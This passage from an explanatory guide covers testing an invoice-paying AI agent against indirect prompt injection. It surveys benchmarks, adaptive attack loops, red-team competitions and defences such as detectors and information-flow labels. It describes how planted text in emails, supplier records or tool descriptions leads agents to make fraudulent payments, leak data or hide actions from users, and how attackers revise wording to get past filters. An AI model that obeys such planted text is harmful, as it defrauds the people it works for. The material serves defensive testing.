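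The two institutes also wrote new attacks against an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others. The strongest existing attack had succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one in 81%. The agent had become better at resisting the published attacks but was still vulnerable to new ones. The new attacks are not public, so the downloadable benchmark contains only the weaker ones.

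Scores from different versions of the benchmark are hard to compare. For the same release of GPT-4o and the same type of attack, the original benchmark gives a success rate of 47.7%, while Inspect Evals reports 31.4%. The later version has different tasks and its own agent software, and the published figures do not show how much each contributed to the difference. Testers should therefore report the benchmark version and agent software along with the model.

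### Why a zero on the old attack means little

AgentDojo's standard attack often fails almost completely against current models. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that it succeeded in less than 10% of cases against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence in place. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports no successes in the banking environment, where it was run on two current models with 20 cases each. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 16%. When the same models ran behind a gateway that checks each action, they still made seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and password changes, and the gateway blocked them.

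Other tests are less reassuring. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model hardened against injection, succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo but more than four times as often on a newer benchmark, *AgentDyn* (2026). In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, people tried to make 13 leading models take harmful actions and hide them from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which Gray Swan published with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, reports success rates from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These per-attempt rates understate the risk from a determined attacker, who can keep trying. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model, though models increasingly resist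 known, fixed attacks.

The competition is now held regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by a developer whose model took part in a related bug bounty, lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026. The old attack is still worth running first on the invoice agent, because an agent that fails it needs no further testing. Passing shows only that the agent resists a wording that developers have been able to study since 2024.

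### A coverage table for the invoice agent

A company can use the AgentDojo design without AgentDojo's tasks. It first lists the channels through which outside text reaches its agent. The invoice agent reads email bodies, attachments, supplier records and tool descriptions, which an outside provider may have written. It also reads any notes the company lets it keep between sessions. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests the same 13 models on two attack surfaces to check whether conclusions from one hold for the other. A company that tests only email bodies assumes that its conclusions also hold for the other channels.

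An attacker's possible goals depend on what the agent can write. The attacker might try to make the agent send an extra payment, pay the genuine invoice to a different payee, email data out, or delete a record. The agent has no deletion tool, but it can blank a ledger entry with "update ledger", which does the same damage if the ledger keeps no old values.

Three user tasks are enough to start with. The employee can ask the agent to pay whatever is due, to pay one named supplier £4,200, or only to list the unpaid invoices. How much the request leaves open affects how often attacks succeed. In AutoDojo's banking cases, its attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action open and 13.9% when the user specified it fully. Listing invoices should produce no writes, so any write in those runs is an error.

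The numbers in the table are counts of attack cases, with one case for each user task that fits the attack. The changed-payee column has two cases per channel because a request to list invoices involves no payee.

| Channel and place of the text | Extra payment | Changed payee | Data sent out | Deletion | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email body, below the invoice details | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
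| Attachment, in the text of the invoice file | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Supplier record, in the free-text notes | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Tool description, for "look up supplier" | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Stored memory, in a note from an earlier session | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 55 |

The tester can make most of the checks using the effect ledger. An extra payment is any payment that the user task did not require, and a changed payee is a payment for the genuine invoice to an account other than the registered one. To detect leaked data, the tester can put an invented phrase in the confidential records and search outgoing mail for it. To detect deletions, the tester compares the ledger entries before and after the run. In the changed-payee cases, the planted text includes an instruction to use another account. A forged email that only states a new account number needs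 a separate test because it contains no instruction.

The tester can place the note in the agent's stored memory before the run. Each case then takes only one session, but it skips the step where the agent decides to save an outsider's text. Testing that step as well takes two sessions per case, with the attacker's email in the first and the payment request in the second.

Each of the 55 cases also needs a clean control, a run with the same user task and records but with a harmless passage, such as a note about delivery times, in place of the planted text. If the agent also fails the control, the attack did not cause the failure. Cases that differ only in the attacker's goal have identical controls, but running one for every case is still useful because it measures benign utility and utility under attack on the same mix of tasks. *Render Before Reading* runs controls for 130 AgentDojo cases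 by removing the planted text and repeating the same schedule.

The wording around the text should stay the same as well. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), renaming a tool hardly affected AgentDojo's attack success rate. But benign utility on tasks that needed the tool fell from 33.9% to 28.6%, although the agent still called the tool in nearly every run. A control with a different tool name could therefore show a drop in utility unrelated to the planted instruction.

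One run per case is too few. CAISI tried five attacker goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% when counting any success in the 25 attempts. If every case had a 57% chance on every attempt, nearly all would have succeeded at least once. Some cases therefore probably succeed often and others almost never, so the tester needs both repeated runs and a variety of cases.

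With ten repeats, the invoice agent's table comes to 550 attacked runs and 550 clean ones, 1,100 in total. A second wording of the attack would add 550 attacked runs, but the clean runs could be reused. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running AgentDojo's 629 cases on GPT-4o cost about $35. At that price, the 1,100 runs would cost around $60, though a longer task or a more expensive model could raise this considerably.

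The company should keep the results in a table. CAISI's five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and averaging them hid large differences in success rate and damage. If the invoice agent made extra payments in 4 of the 150 runs in the supplier-record row and in no other runs, the company could not tell from the overall attack success rate of 0.7% how serious the problem was or where to fix it.

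### Where in the task the agent meets the text

The position of the planted text affects the result, partly because the agent may finish before reaching it. The preprint *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini in 20 small scenarios, such as looking up meetings or summarising a file, each with a planned sequence of three tools. Rashidi put the attacker's text in the result of the first tool, then the second, and so on up to a fifth position, and ran each scenario once at each position.

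| Position of the text | Followed | Resisted | Not reached | Success, all runs | Success, runs that reached the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0% |

The last column is calculated from Rashidi's counts. Between the first and second positions, the success rate falls by two-thirds across all runs, but only from 67% to 57% among runs that reached the text. Most of the decline happened because the agent answered the user before reaching the text. The fourth and fifth positions are outside the planned sequence, so we can infer very little from their zeros. At most seven runs reached the text at each position after the first, so the study can't show whether a model becomes more resistant later in a task.

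Rashidi concludes that cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 67% of the successful attacks. That figure depends on the scenarios tested, many of which the agent could solve with one tool call. In the file scenarios, where the agent usually had to open a document before summarising it, instructions planted in the second tool's result succeeded in three of four runs. The invoice agent has to look up a supplier's bank details before paying, so instructions planted in the supplier record would reach it on almost every payment, even though it reads the mailbox first.

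Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the planted instructions at any position. However, in 9 of its 20 runs with text in the first position, it called no tools. For example, it answered a question about the week's meetings without opening the calendar. Only the other 11 runs, in which it used at least one tool, count as evidence of resistance.

As with tool faults, the tester should log for every run whether the agent encountered the planted text. The invoice agent, for instance, might never open an attachment containing that text if the email already states the amount. Rashidi inferred encounters from the number of tool calls. This can give the wrong answer when an agent calls the tools in an unexpected order, as happened in one scenario. Software at the service boundary can record encounters directly.

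The position of the planted instruction within a single tool result matters too. Debenedetti and colleagues found that instructions near the end of a result worked best, with an average success rate of up to 70% on GPT-4o. An attacker can sometimes get text placed there, for instance when a tool sorts its results by date. Some email cases should therefore put the attacker's message last in the mailbox listing.

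### Generating the environments and the injection points

Writing environments and cases by hand takes a lot of work, and people tend to plant text in the places they already have in mind. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026, preprint) automates most of the process. A language model reads example tasks from two public datasets, infers the system they need, including its records, rules and tools, and writes that system as a working program. One agent tries out the tools while another checks that the results obey the rules, and the software discards environments that score too low. The software then fills the remaining environments with data and writes long user tasks for them.

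ToolHazard then looks for injection points in three steps. It first selects the fields that can hold ordinary sentences, such as an email body or a comment, and drops fields such as dates and ID numbers. A language model next reads the tools' code to identify which tools write to each field and which read from it. Finally, ToolHazard keeps only the fields that have both kinds of tool, because an attacker needs a way to insert text and the agent needs a way to read it.

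An agent also performs each user task without an attack, and ToolHazard drops any injection point the agent never reads. Of 51 environments set aside for testing, 28 had a usable point. For each attack, a model chooses a point and a harmful goal, and the software adds text in one of six fixed styles to the field's existing text. Generated code then checks the environment's final state to determine whether the user task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The resulting benchmark has 87 user tasks that take 15.6 steps on average, compared with 4.2 in AgentDojo.

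Mou and colleagues tested seven models. The oldest style of attack almost always failed, with success rates of 1.2% on GPT-5 and 3.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most effective style for each model reached 59.1% and 63.2%, respectively. The rates reflect the share of checks that passed, so a partly completed attack can count in part. Even so, the gap is large enough that a tester who had used only the oldest style would have thought both models nearly immune.

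Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 80% to 83% of the user's work under every attack style, about as much as with no attack. An employee could therefore receive the expected result from an agent that had also obeyed an attacker. By contrast, GPT-4.1's completion rate fell from 78.6% to 41.3% under one style.

Attacks worked better when the agent read the planted text earlier in the task. ToolHazard had kept only the points that the agent read in a clean run, so this is better evidence that timing matters than Rashidi's overall rates. Planted text was also more effective in the last field of a tool's result, which agrees with AgentDojo, and plain text results were riskier than structured formats such as JSON.

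The method has limits that matter for the invoice agent. Mou and colleagues describe it as a stress test, not an estimate of risk in production, because generated environments may lack the peculiarities of real company systems. It also finds new places to plant an attack but no new styles of attack. The search only considers fields that an available tool can write to. None of the invoice agent's five tools edits the supplier record, so a search limited to those tools would skip it, although a supplier might still be able to change its own notes through a web portal that the agent never uses. The search also covers only stored data, so the company would have to write the tool-description cases by hand.

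## Attackers that adapt to the agent

If a fraudster's planted text fails to make an agent move money, the fraudster can reword it and send another email. Most of the test cases described so far don't cover this, because the tester chooses the wording before the agent runs. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text based on how the agent or its defences responded. In CAISI's hijacking tests of January 2025, the strongest attack written for the tested agent succeeded about seven times as often as the strongest existing attack.

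### The search loop

In an adaptive test, an attacker, usually a language model, writes a text to plant in the test environment. Software inserts the text and runs the agent on the user's task, and a checker determines whether the agent took the action the attack was meant to cause. If it did not, the attacker receives some information about the run and revises the text. The process repeats until an attack succeeds or the test reaches a preset limit, such as 64 attempts.

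*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, builds a version of this loop for agents that operate a web browser. The software restores the same saved environment before every attempt, and the test for success never changes. The attacker can alter only the wording, format and position of the planted text. After a failure, the checker lists the parts of the goal that are still missing, and a language model called the critic reads the run to work out why. Another model then revises the text.

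A search like this can get stuck producing variations on one idea. To prevent that, the software groups earlier attempts by strategy and by what they lacked. It favours the groups that came closest to success, gives a bonus to those it has tried less often, and sometimes goes back to the original text. Suppose the invoice agent looked up a fraudulent account but did not pay it because the amount matched no invoice. The next version might keep the text that prompted the lookup and change the amount.

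The tester should also check that the agent can carry out the attacker's goal at all. In *AUTOPI*, a preprint on automated attacks, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) gave the agent each attacker's goal 50 times as an ordinary user request. They treated the share of goals that the agent completed at least once as a rough ceiling on the attack success rate.

### What a success rate has to state

The success rate from an adaptive test means little without the number of attempts per case. It also matters whether the rate counts cases with at least one success or averages over all attempts. Chen and colleagues' attacker succeeded within 64 attempts on 93.55% of tasks against an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It made 9.73 attempts per task on average, with each failed search counted as 64. That is 958 successes in about 9,960 attempts, so the same test also gives a success rate of 9.6% per attempt.

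Testers should also state what the attacker can see. Damianakis and Psounis's attacker sees the user's request, the agent's tool calls, their results and the agent's visible replies, but not the developer's standing instructions or the model's hidden reasoning. A real attacker might see much less, such as only whether the stolen money arrived.

The definition of success can change the result as much as the budget does. In a separate test of unrevised injections, Chen and colleagues had a judge model count any movement towards the planted instruction as success, even adopting a requested tone. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 5 followed the instruction on at least 19.74% of pages. In the adaptive test, where the checker counted an injection only if it achieved the attacker's goal, unrevised injections succeeded on 2.05% of a smaller set of tasks. The stricter definition is more useful for an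 agent with write access because the effect ledger can confirm whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

A simple formula connects the two kinds of rate. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. The formula is only an approximation in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by Gray Swan in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

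The gap probably arises, as in CAISI's repeated attempts, because some cases are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the same text works one time in ten in the supplier notes but never in an attachment. With equal numbers of each case, the average is 5%, so the formula predicts a success in 99% of cases after 100 attempts. The true figure is 50%, because attacks through the attachment never succeed.

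When the attacker learns between attempts, the formula's prediction can instead be too low. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much learning contributes, using a benchmark in which one model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers its earlier attempts and the responses, while the defending model starts a new session every round. On three scenarios, the attacker won 13 of 36 contests with this memory and none of 36 without it, with 15 attempts either way.

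Across all 21 scenarios, attackers' success rates in the first round were 0% to 1%. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rates were still rising when the contests ended. The abstract that Jain and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0%. The benchmark judges success by checking the model's output, for example for a protected password. It executes no tools, so a successful attack is not a completed write.

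Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also showed opposite weaknesses that the averages hide. Jain and colleagues repeated two scenarios with more contests. In the first, attackers extracted a password from Opus in 30 of 60 contests and from Gemini in 3 of 60. In the second, attackers used a forged claim of authority and succeeded in none of 60 contests against Opus and 26 of 60 against Gemini. A company worried about fake instructions from its finance director would learn more from the second scenario than from the average.

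In another experiment, the attack success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defending model could remember earlier rounds. An invoice agent that starts a new session for every batch of mail would not have this advantage.

### Adapted attacks on browser agents

Chen and colleagues ran their loop on 1,024 tasks against seven models, with up to 64 attempts per task. A browser agent in public use had encountered most of the original texts on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the attacker succeeded. The first column covers a single attempt with the original text, and the others cover the whole search.

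| Model | Original text | Adapted, state-changing | Adapted, answer only | Adapted, all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 7.90% | 40.57% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 28.52% | 81.43% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 59.45% | 86.00% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 83.51% | 96.86% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 82.13% | 98.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 90.03% | 96.86% | 95.02% |
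| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 91.41% | 97.00% | 95.41% |

The original texts would have been a poor guide for choosing a model. They succeeded less often against Kimi K2 than against Sonnet 5, but after adaptation, attacks succeeded most often against Kimi K2 and least often against Sonnet 5. Applying the formula to the first column doesn't help either. It predicts 73% for Sonnet 5 after 64 attempts, which is far too high, and 27% for GPT-5.5, which is far too low.

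The difference between the two kinds of goal matters directly for write access. An answer-only attack tries to change what the agent tells the user, while a state-changing attack must change the test environment's records. State-changing attacks were much less successful against Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain this, because such attacks succeeded in 59% to 91% of tasks against the other five models. The published percentages imply that about 290 tasks had state-changing goals and that attacks succeeded in about 23 of them against Sonnet 5.

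The answer-only rate still matters when the state-changing rate is low. If the invoice agent can only prepare payments for an employee to approve, an attacker who changes the agent's summary of an invoice may get the employee to approve a payment to the wrong account.

Many of the successes came early. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the attacker had succeeded on 78.91% of tasks after eight attempts. A small company could therefore start with eight attempts and add more only if none succeeds. The percentages may not carry over to the invoice agent, because all the attacks took place in simulated environments and a browser agent reads longer, messier pages than an accounts assistant that reads mail. Even so, the gap between original and adapted attacks is a strong reason to run the loop on that agent.

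### Human attackers in a public competition

People can also revise attacks, as they did in the Gray Swan competition, where participants could try a text, read the agent's response and revise the text before submitting it for judging. He, Zharmagambetov and their co-authors reported in March 2026 that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against the 13 models over three weeks and succeeded 8,648 times.

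The competition's rates of 0.5% to 8.5% are the share of all attempts that succeeded. Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the 8.5% rate, they succeeded at least once in all 37.

The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 therefore cannot be compared directly with the 30.66% for Sonnet 5 in BrowseSafe++. The first figure is a share of attempts, and the second is a share of tasks with up to 64 attempts each. Using the 35% instead would not solve the problem, because the tasks and the attacks were different. Opus 4.5 faced over 300 attempts per scenario on average, from people who chose which scenarios to attack and usually had to hide the result.

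After the competition, the organisers re-ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Success rates depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never succeeded against Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attack texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

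Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replayed attacks from 62 successful contests. The attacks succeeded again in 67% of trials against the original model but in only 12% against the others. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 trials against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while those found against Gemini succeeded in 6 of 114 against GPT-5.4. Attacks are therefore most useful for testing a model if they were found against that model or a more resistant one, and resisting attacks found against weaker models is little evidence of safety.

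### How good the attacker has to be

An adaptive test can give a falsely low attack success rate if its attacker is weak. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compared attackers in AgentDojo on 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal. They ran every search four times and tested each resulting text six times.

In one set of searches, a language model looked for attack texts that would work across many tasks. With GPT-5 as the attacker, these texts succeeded in 4.7% of runs against an agent that also used GPT-5. With the smaller GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the rate was 0.4%, so a tester who had used only that model might have approved the agent. Some attacking models also refuse to write attacks. Before Hofer and colleagues changed GPT-5-mini's instructions, 37% of the texts it left at the end of unsuccessful searches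 were empty. Testers should log refusals, because an empty text doesn't test the agent.

The same study shows why an average success rate is not enough. On GPT-5, texts written for one particular task succeeded in 4.5% of runs, almost the same rate as the general texts. But the general texts succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs, compared with only about 14% for the task-specific texts. Fixing a few bad cases might therefore be enough against the task-specific texts, but not against the general ones.

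Even many attempts do not always produce a high success rate. Damianakis and Psounis started with AgentDojo's standard attack and revised it up to 600 times per case. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, the success rate rose from 10.4% to 68.2%. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, it rose only from four of 97 cases to six, and none of the three other attack programs they ran did better. This is the best evidence here that some models resist adaptive attacks well. However, small or mid-sized open models wrote the attacks, and a stronger attacker might have found more that worked.

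Damianakis and Psounis also classified the successful attacks using a catalogue of 34 techniques. With 529 attempts per case against Qwen3.6-35B, revising the standard attack succeeded in 67.0% of cases but used only 20 of the techniques. Trying every kind of attack in turn and revising the failures succeeded in 42.9% of cases but used 31 techniques. The first method is better for measuring how easily the agent fails, and the second for finding weaknesses to fix. Using several attacking models can also help. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, three together found about twice as many distinct successful texts as the best one alone, though in three times as many contests.

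### What developers report

Model developers now publish injection results in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, separated the results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. According to VentureBeat, attacks on an agent that operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These two rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test may have been small. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards, so results from one setting can be a poor guide to results in another.

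The card for Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these results from Gray Swan's benchmark:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | | 16.5% |
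| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 20.8% |

The card also reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder covered under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The progress since Opus 4.8 looks real, but "solved" is too strong. Even the most resistant model in the table failed in 2% of cases within 15 attempts, and 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a failure rate of one or two per cent. Sonnet 5's failure rate was 5.9% on Gray Swan's benchmark and 30.66% on BrowseSafe++, where the attacker could revise its texts up to 64 times. The tasks also differed, so revision may not explain the whole gap.

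Damianakis and Psounis note that Anthropic and Google, in their autumn 2026 reports, replayed a fixed set of attacks from the Gray Swan competition. If the July figures came from the same procedure, the 15 attempts were 15 old attacks, with no revision between attempts.

Anthropic warns in its card for Claude Opus 5.5 that fixed sets of known attacks can give false reassurance, and it also runs adaptive tests for coding and computer use. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon includes an adaptive test of an earlier model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. An attacker free to choose any technique succeeded within 150 attempts in 40% of tool-use scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to one technique, imitating the markers that separate speakers in a conversation, the rate rose to 64%. The unrestricted attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique, so even a developer's own adaptive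 test can understate what an attacker could achieve.

### Whether testers have too much access

Real attackers usually work under tighter limits than testers do. Participants in the competition could read the conversation up to the planted text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Damianakis and Psounis call their test conditions deliberately permissive, since a real attacker rarely knows the deployment and risks discovery with every failed attempt. The competition report goes too far in describing its rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because better attackers might have succeeded more often. Damianakis and Psounis are more careful, stating that their figures neither estimate the risk in actual use nor limit what other kinds of attacker could do.

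How much the extra access matters depends on what it reveals. Knowing the user's exact task may add little, since Hofer and colleagues' general texts did as well on average against GPT-5 as the task-specific ones. But the general texts never succeeded on travel tasks, which the search had not included, so the attacker did need to know the type of work, which a fraudster who sends invoices to a company can guess.

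Seeing the agent's responses seems to matter more. Jain and colleagues' attacker never succeeded without its memory of earlier rounds, so a fraudster who learned nothing from failed emails might also do badly. But the fraudster may be able to practice elsewhere, by subscribing to the invoice agent if it is a commercial product or by building a similar agent on the same model if it isn't. The replay results suggest that attacks found this way would often work on the real agent.

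The company can test both situations with two searches. In one, the attacker sees the full transcript of every run. In the other, it sees only what a supplier would see, which is any money or email it receives from the agent. With the 55 cases from the coverage table and a budget of 64 attempts per case, each search needs at most 3,520 runs, which would cost about $200 at AgentDojo's original price per run, plus the cost of the attacking model. The company should then replay every successful text about ten times to separate reliable attacks from lucky ones. If attacks succeed only with the full transcript, the agent's safety depends on attackers not having a copy of the agent to practise on.

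## Testing the agent together with its defences

Most of the attacks described so far ran against a model in a simple harness. The invoice agent that gets write access may also have a warning in its prompt, a filter on incoming mail and rules about which payments can go out. Each of these defences can change the result of an attack, as can the choice of model, so the company should test the complete system in the configuration it plans to deploy.

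Scoring an agent and its defences separately can mislead. When *AutoDojo* ran AgentDojo's standard attack against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases. Even a filter that did nothing would have appeared to stop almost every attack on that model. The tester should therefore run each case with the defence on and with it off, and repeat both when the model changes.

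Defences can add instructions to the prompt, remove suspect text before the model reads it, or check the model's proposed tool calls against rules outside the model.

### Instructions in the prompt

Adding text to the prompt is the easiest defence to set up. Spotlighting marks where outside text begins and ends, so that the model can treat it as data. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result. Both depend on the model following the added text.

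In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested these two methods and ten other defences. Two of the 12 protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the rest mainly against prompt injection. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks came from automated search or a language model trained to write them, and others from a competition with over 500 participants. They did not try to minimise computation, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation it would take.

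On AgentDojo, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, but the automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The same types of attack worked with and without the defences' added instructions. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, allowed about 2% of the fixed attacks but 96% of the adapted ones.

The 12 defences were tested on different benchmarks and against different attacks, so these rates can't be used to rank them. The tester should run an adaptive search against the final wording of the invoice agent's prompt, and run it again if anyone edits the prompt.

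### Detectors that remove suspect text

A detector is usually a small classifier that reads a tool result and flags text that looks like an injected instruction, so that other software can remove it or stop the run. Nasr and colleagues got past three detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Their search received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a fraudster would rarely see.

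The attacker in *AutoDojo* learned only how often its text had succeeded, and revised it six times for each target. The PIGuard filter blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 4.6% did. A filter's protection can therefore vary widely with the attacker and the model. Earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defences they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with success rates above 50%.

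Detectors can also remove text that the agent needs. In *AutoDojo*, PIGuard and Protect AI cut every model's completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half when no attack was present. This is a particular problem for an accounts assistant because an invoice is a request to pay someone. The test set should include genuine reminders, new payment terms and demands for payment by Friday, so the company can count how many the detector removes.

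Even with filters, attacks succeeded more often when the user left the action open. On GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks on such tasks succeeded 46% to 54% of the time against PIGuard, Protect AI and a third filter, DataFilter. Against PIGuard, they succeeded 54.2% of the time on these tasks and 17.3% on fully specified ones. If the user has told the agent to act on whatever it finds, the attacker's text can look like ordinary data. A filter test that uses only precise requests, such as paying one named supplier £4,200, would miss this weakness.

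### How a label blocks a payment

Rules outside the model do not need to recognise an attack. One version, information-flow control, labels data by its source and checks the labels before a tool call runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind.

1. The employee asks the agent to pay a named supplier's latest invoice. The request carries the label "trusted".
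2. The agent calls "read mail". Anyone can send mail to the company, so the tool labels the email "untrusted".
3. FIDES stores the email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If the email went into the prompt, everything the model produced afterwards would count as untrusted, because data derived from several inputs is trusted only if all of them are.
4. The model needs an account number, so it asks a second model to extract one from the email. The second model has no tools, so an instruction in the email cannot make it pay anyone. Its answer goes into another variable, which inherits the untrusted label.
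5. The model proposes a call to "create payment" and puts that variable in the account field.
6. Before the call runs, the policy engine, which is ordinary software, checks the labels. The company's rule requires both the decision to pay and the account number to be trusted. The decision is trusted because the model has seen only trusted text, but the account number is not, so the engine blocks the call.

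The outcome is the same however persuasive the email is, even if it contains no instruction. If the agent takes the account number from a supplier register that only staff can edit, the number is trusted and the payment can go ahead.

The amount is harder to protect because it comes from the invoice, which is untrusted. A rule that every field must come from a trusted source would block most genuine payments, but a rule that ignores the amount would let an attacker change £4,200 to £42,000. The company could require the amount to match a purchase order, or ask a person to approve any payment above a limit.

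FIDES also lets the model read a stored email directly, but the model's prompt then becomes untrusted and the engine blocks later payments, including correct ones. CaMeL, which also tracks where data came from, is stricter because its plan cannot depend on what the tools return. This makes it poorly suited to a request to do whatever an email asks.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) developed Progent, which uses rules instead of labels. The rules specify which tools the agent may call and with which inputs, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program uses formal logic to check whether a change would permit any new call. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, while the others need approval. In the developers' own tests on AgentDojo, the attack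 success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and 6% of the changes needed approval. Progent can be set to approve every change automatically, so a test has to use the setting that the company will use.

Testing a system of labels mostly means looking for wrong labels. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted. For the invoice agent, the tester could put a different account number in each channel from the coverage table and check which numbers the payment tool accepts. The supplier register needs separate labels for its fields if suppliers can edit their own notes. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so the guarantee doesn't cover text planted there, and the descriptions need another safeguard.

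Labels on tool calls also do nothing about a false summary that leads an employee to make the wrong payment.

### Adaptive attacks on the rules

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences, none of which checked tool calls against fixed rules. *AutoDojo* included four that do so at least in part, among them Progent and CaMeL. Its adapted attacks succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent on GPT-4o-mini. Against DRIFT, which combines rules with a language model that looks for injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2.6% for the fixed attack to 6.4% for the adapted ones. Attacks on Progent, DRIFT and a system called ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time on every type of task, including those where the user's request left the action open, which had produced high rates against filters. When a request names no action, Progent and DRIFT often permit only tools that read data, which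 rules out the attacker's payment however the injected text is worded.

The defences also reduced task completion. With no attack present, DRIFT lowered it from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most seven percentage points. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. These results probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because the tests allowed only six revisions.

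Narisetty and colleagues examined Progent more closely. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds agent-security tools on the same principle as Progent, and their results have not been peer-reviewed. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote Progent's rules. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, paired each one with every attacker goal, and ran the full set three times. Their adaptive attack used a single hand-written template, designed to make the rule-writing model treat the attacker's action as a normal part of the task.

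| Mean of three environments | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
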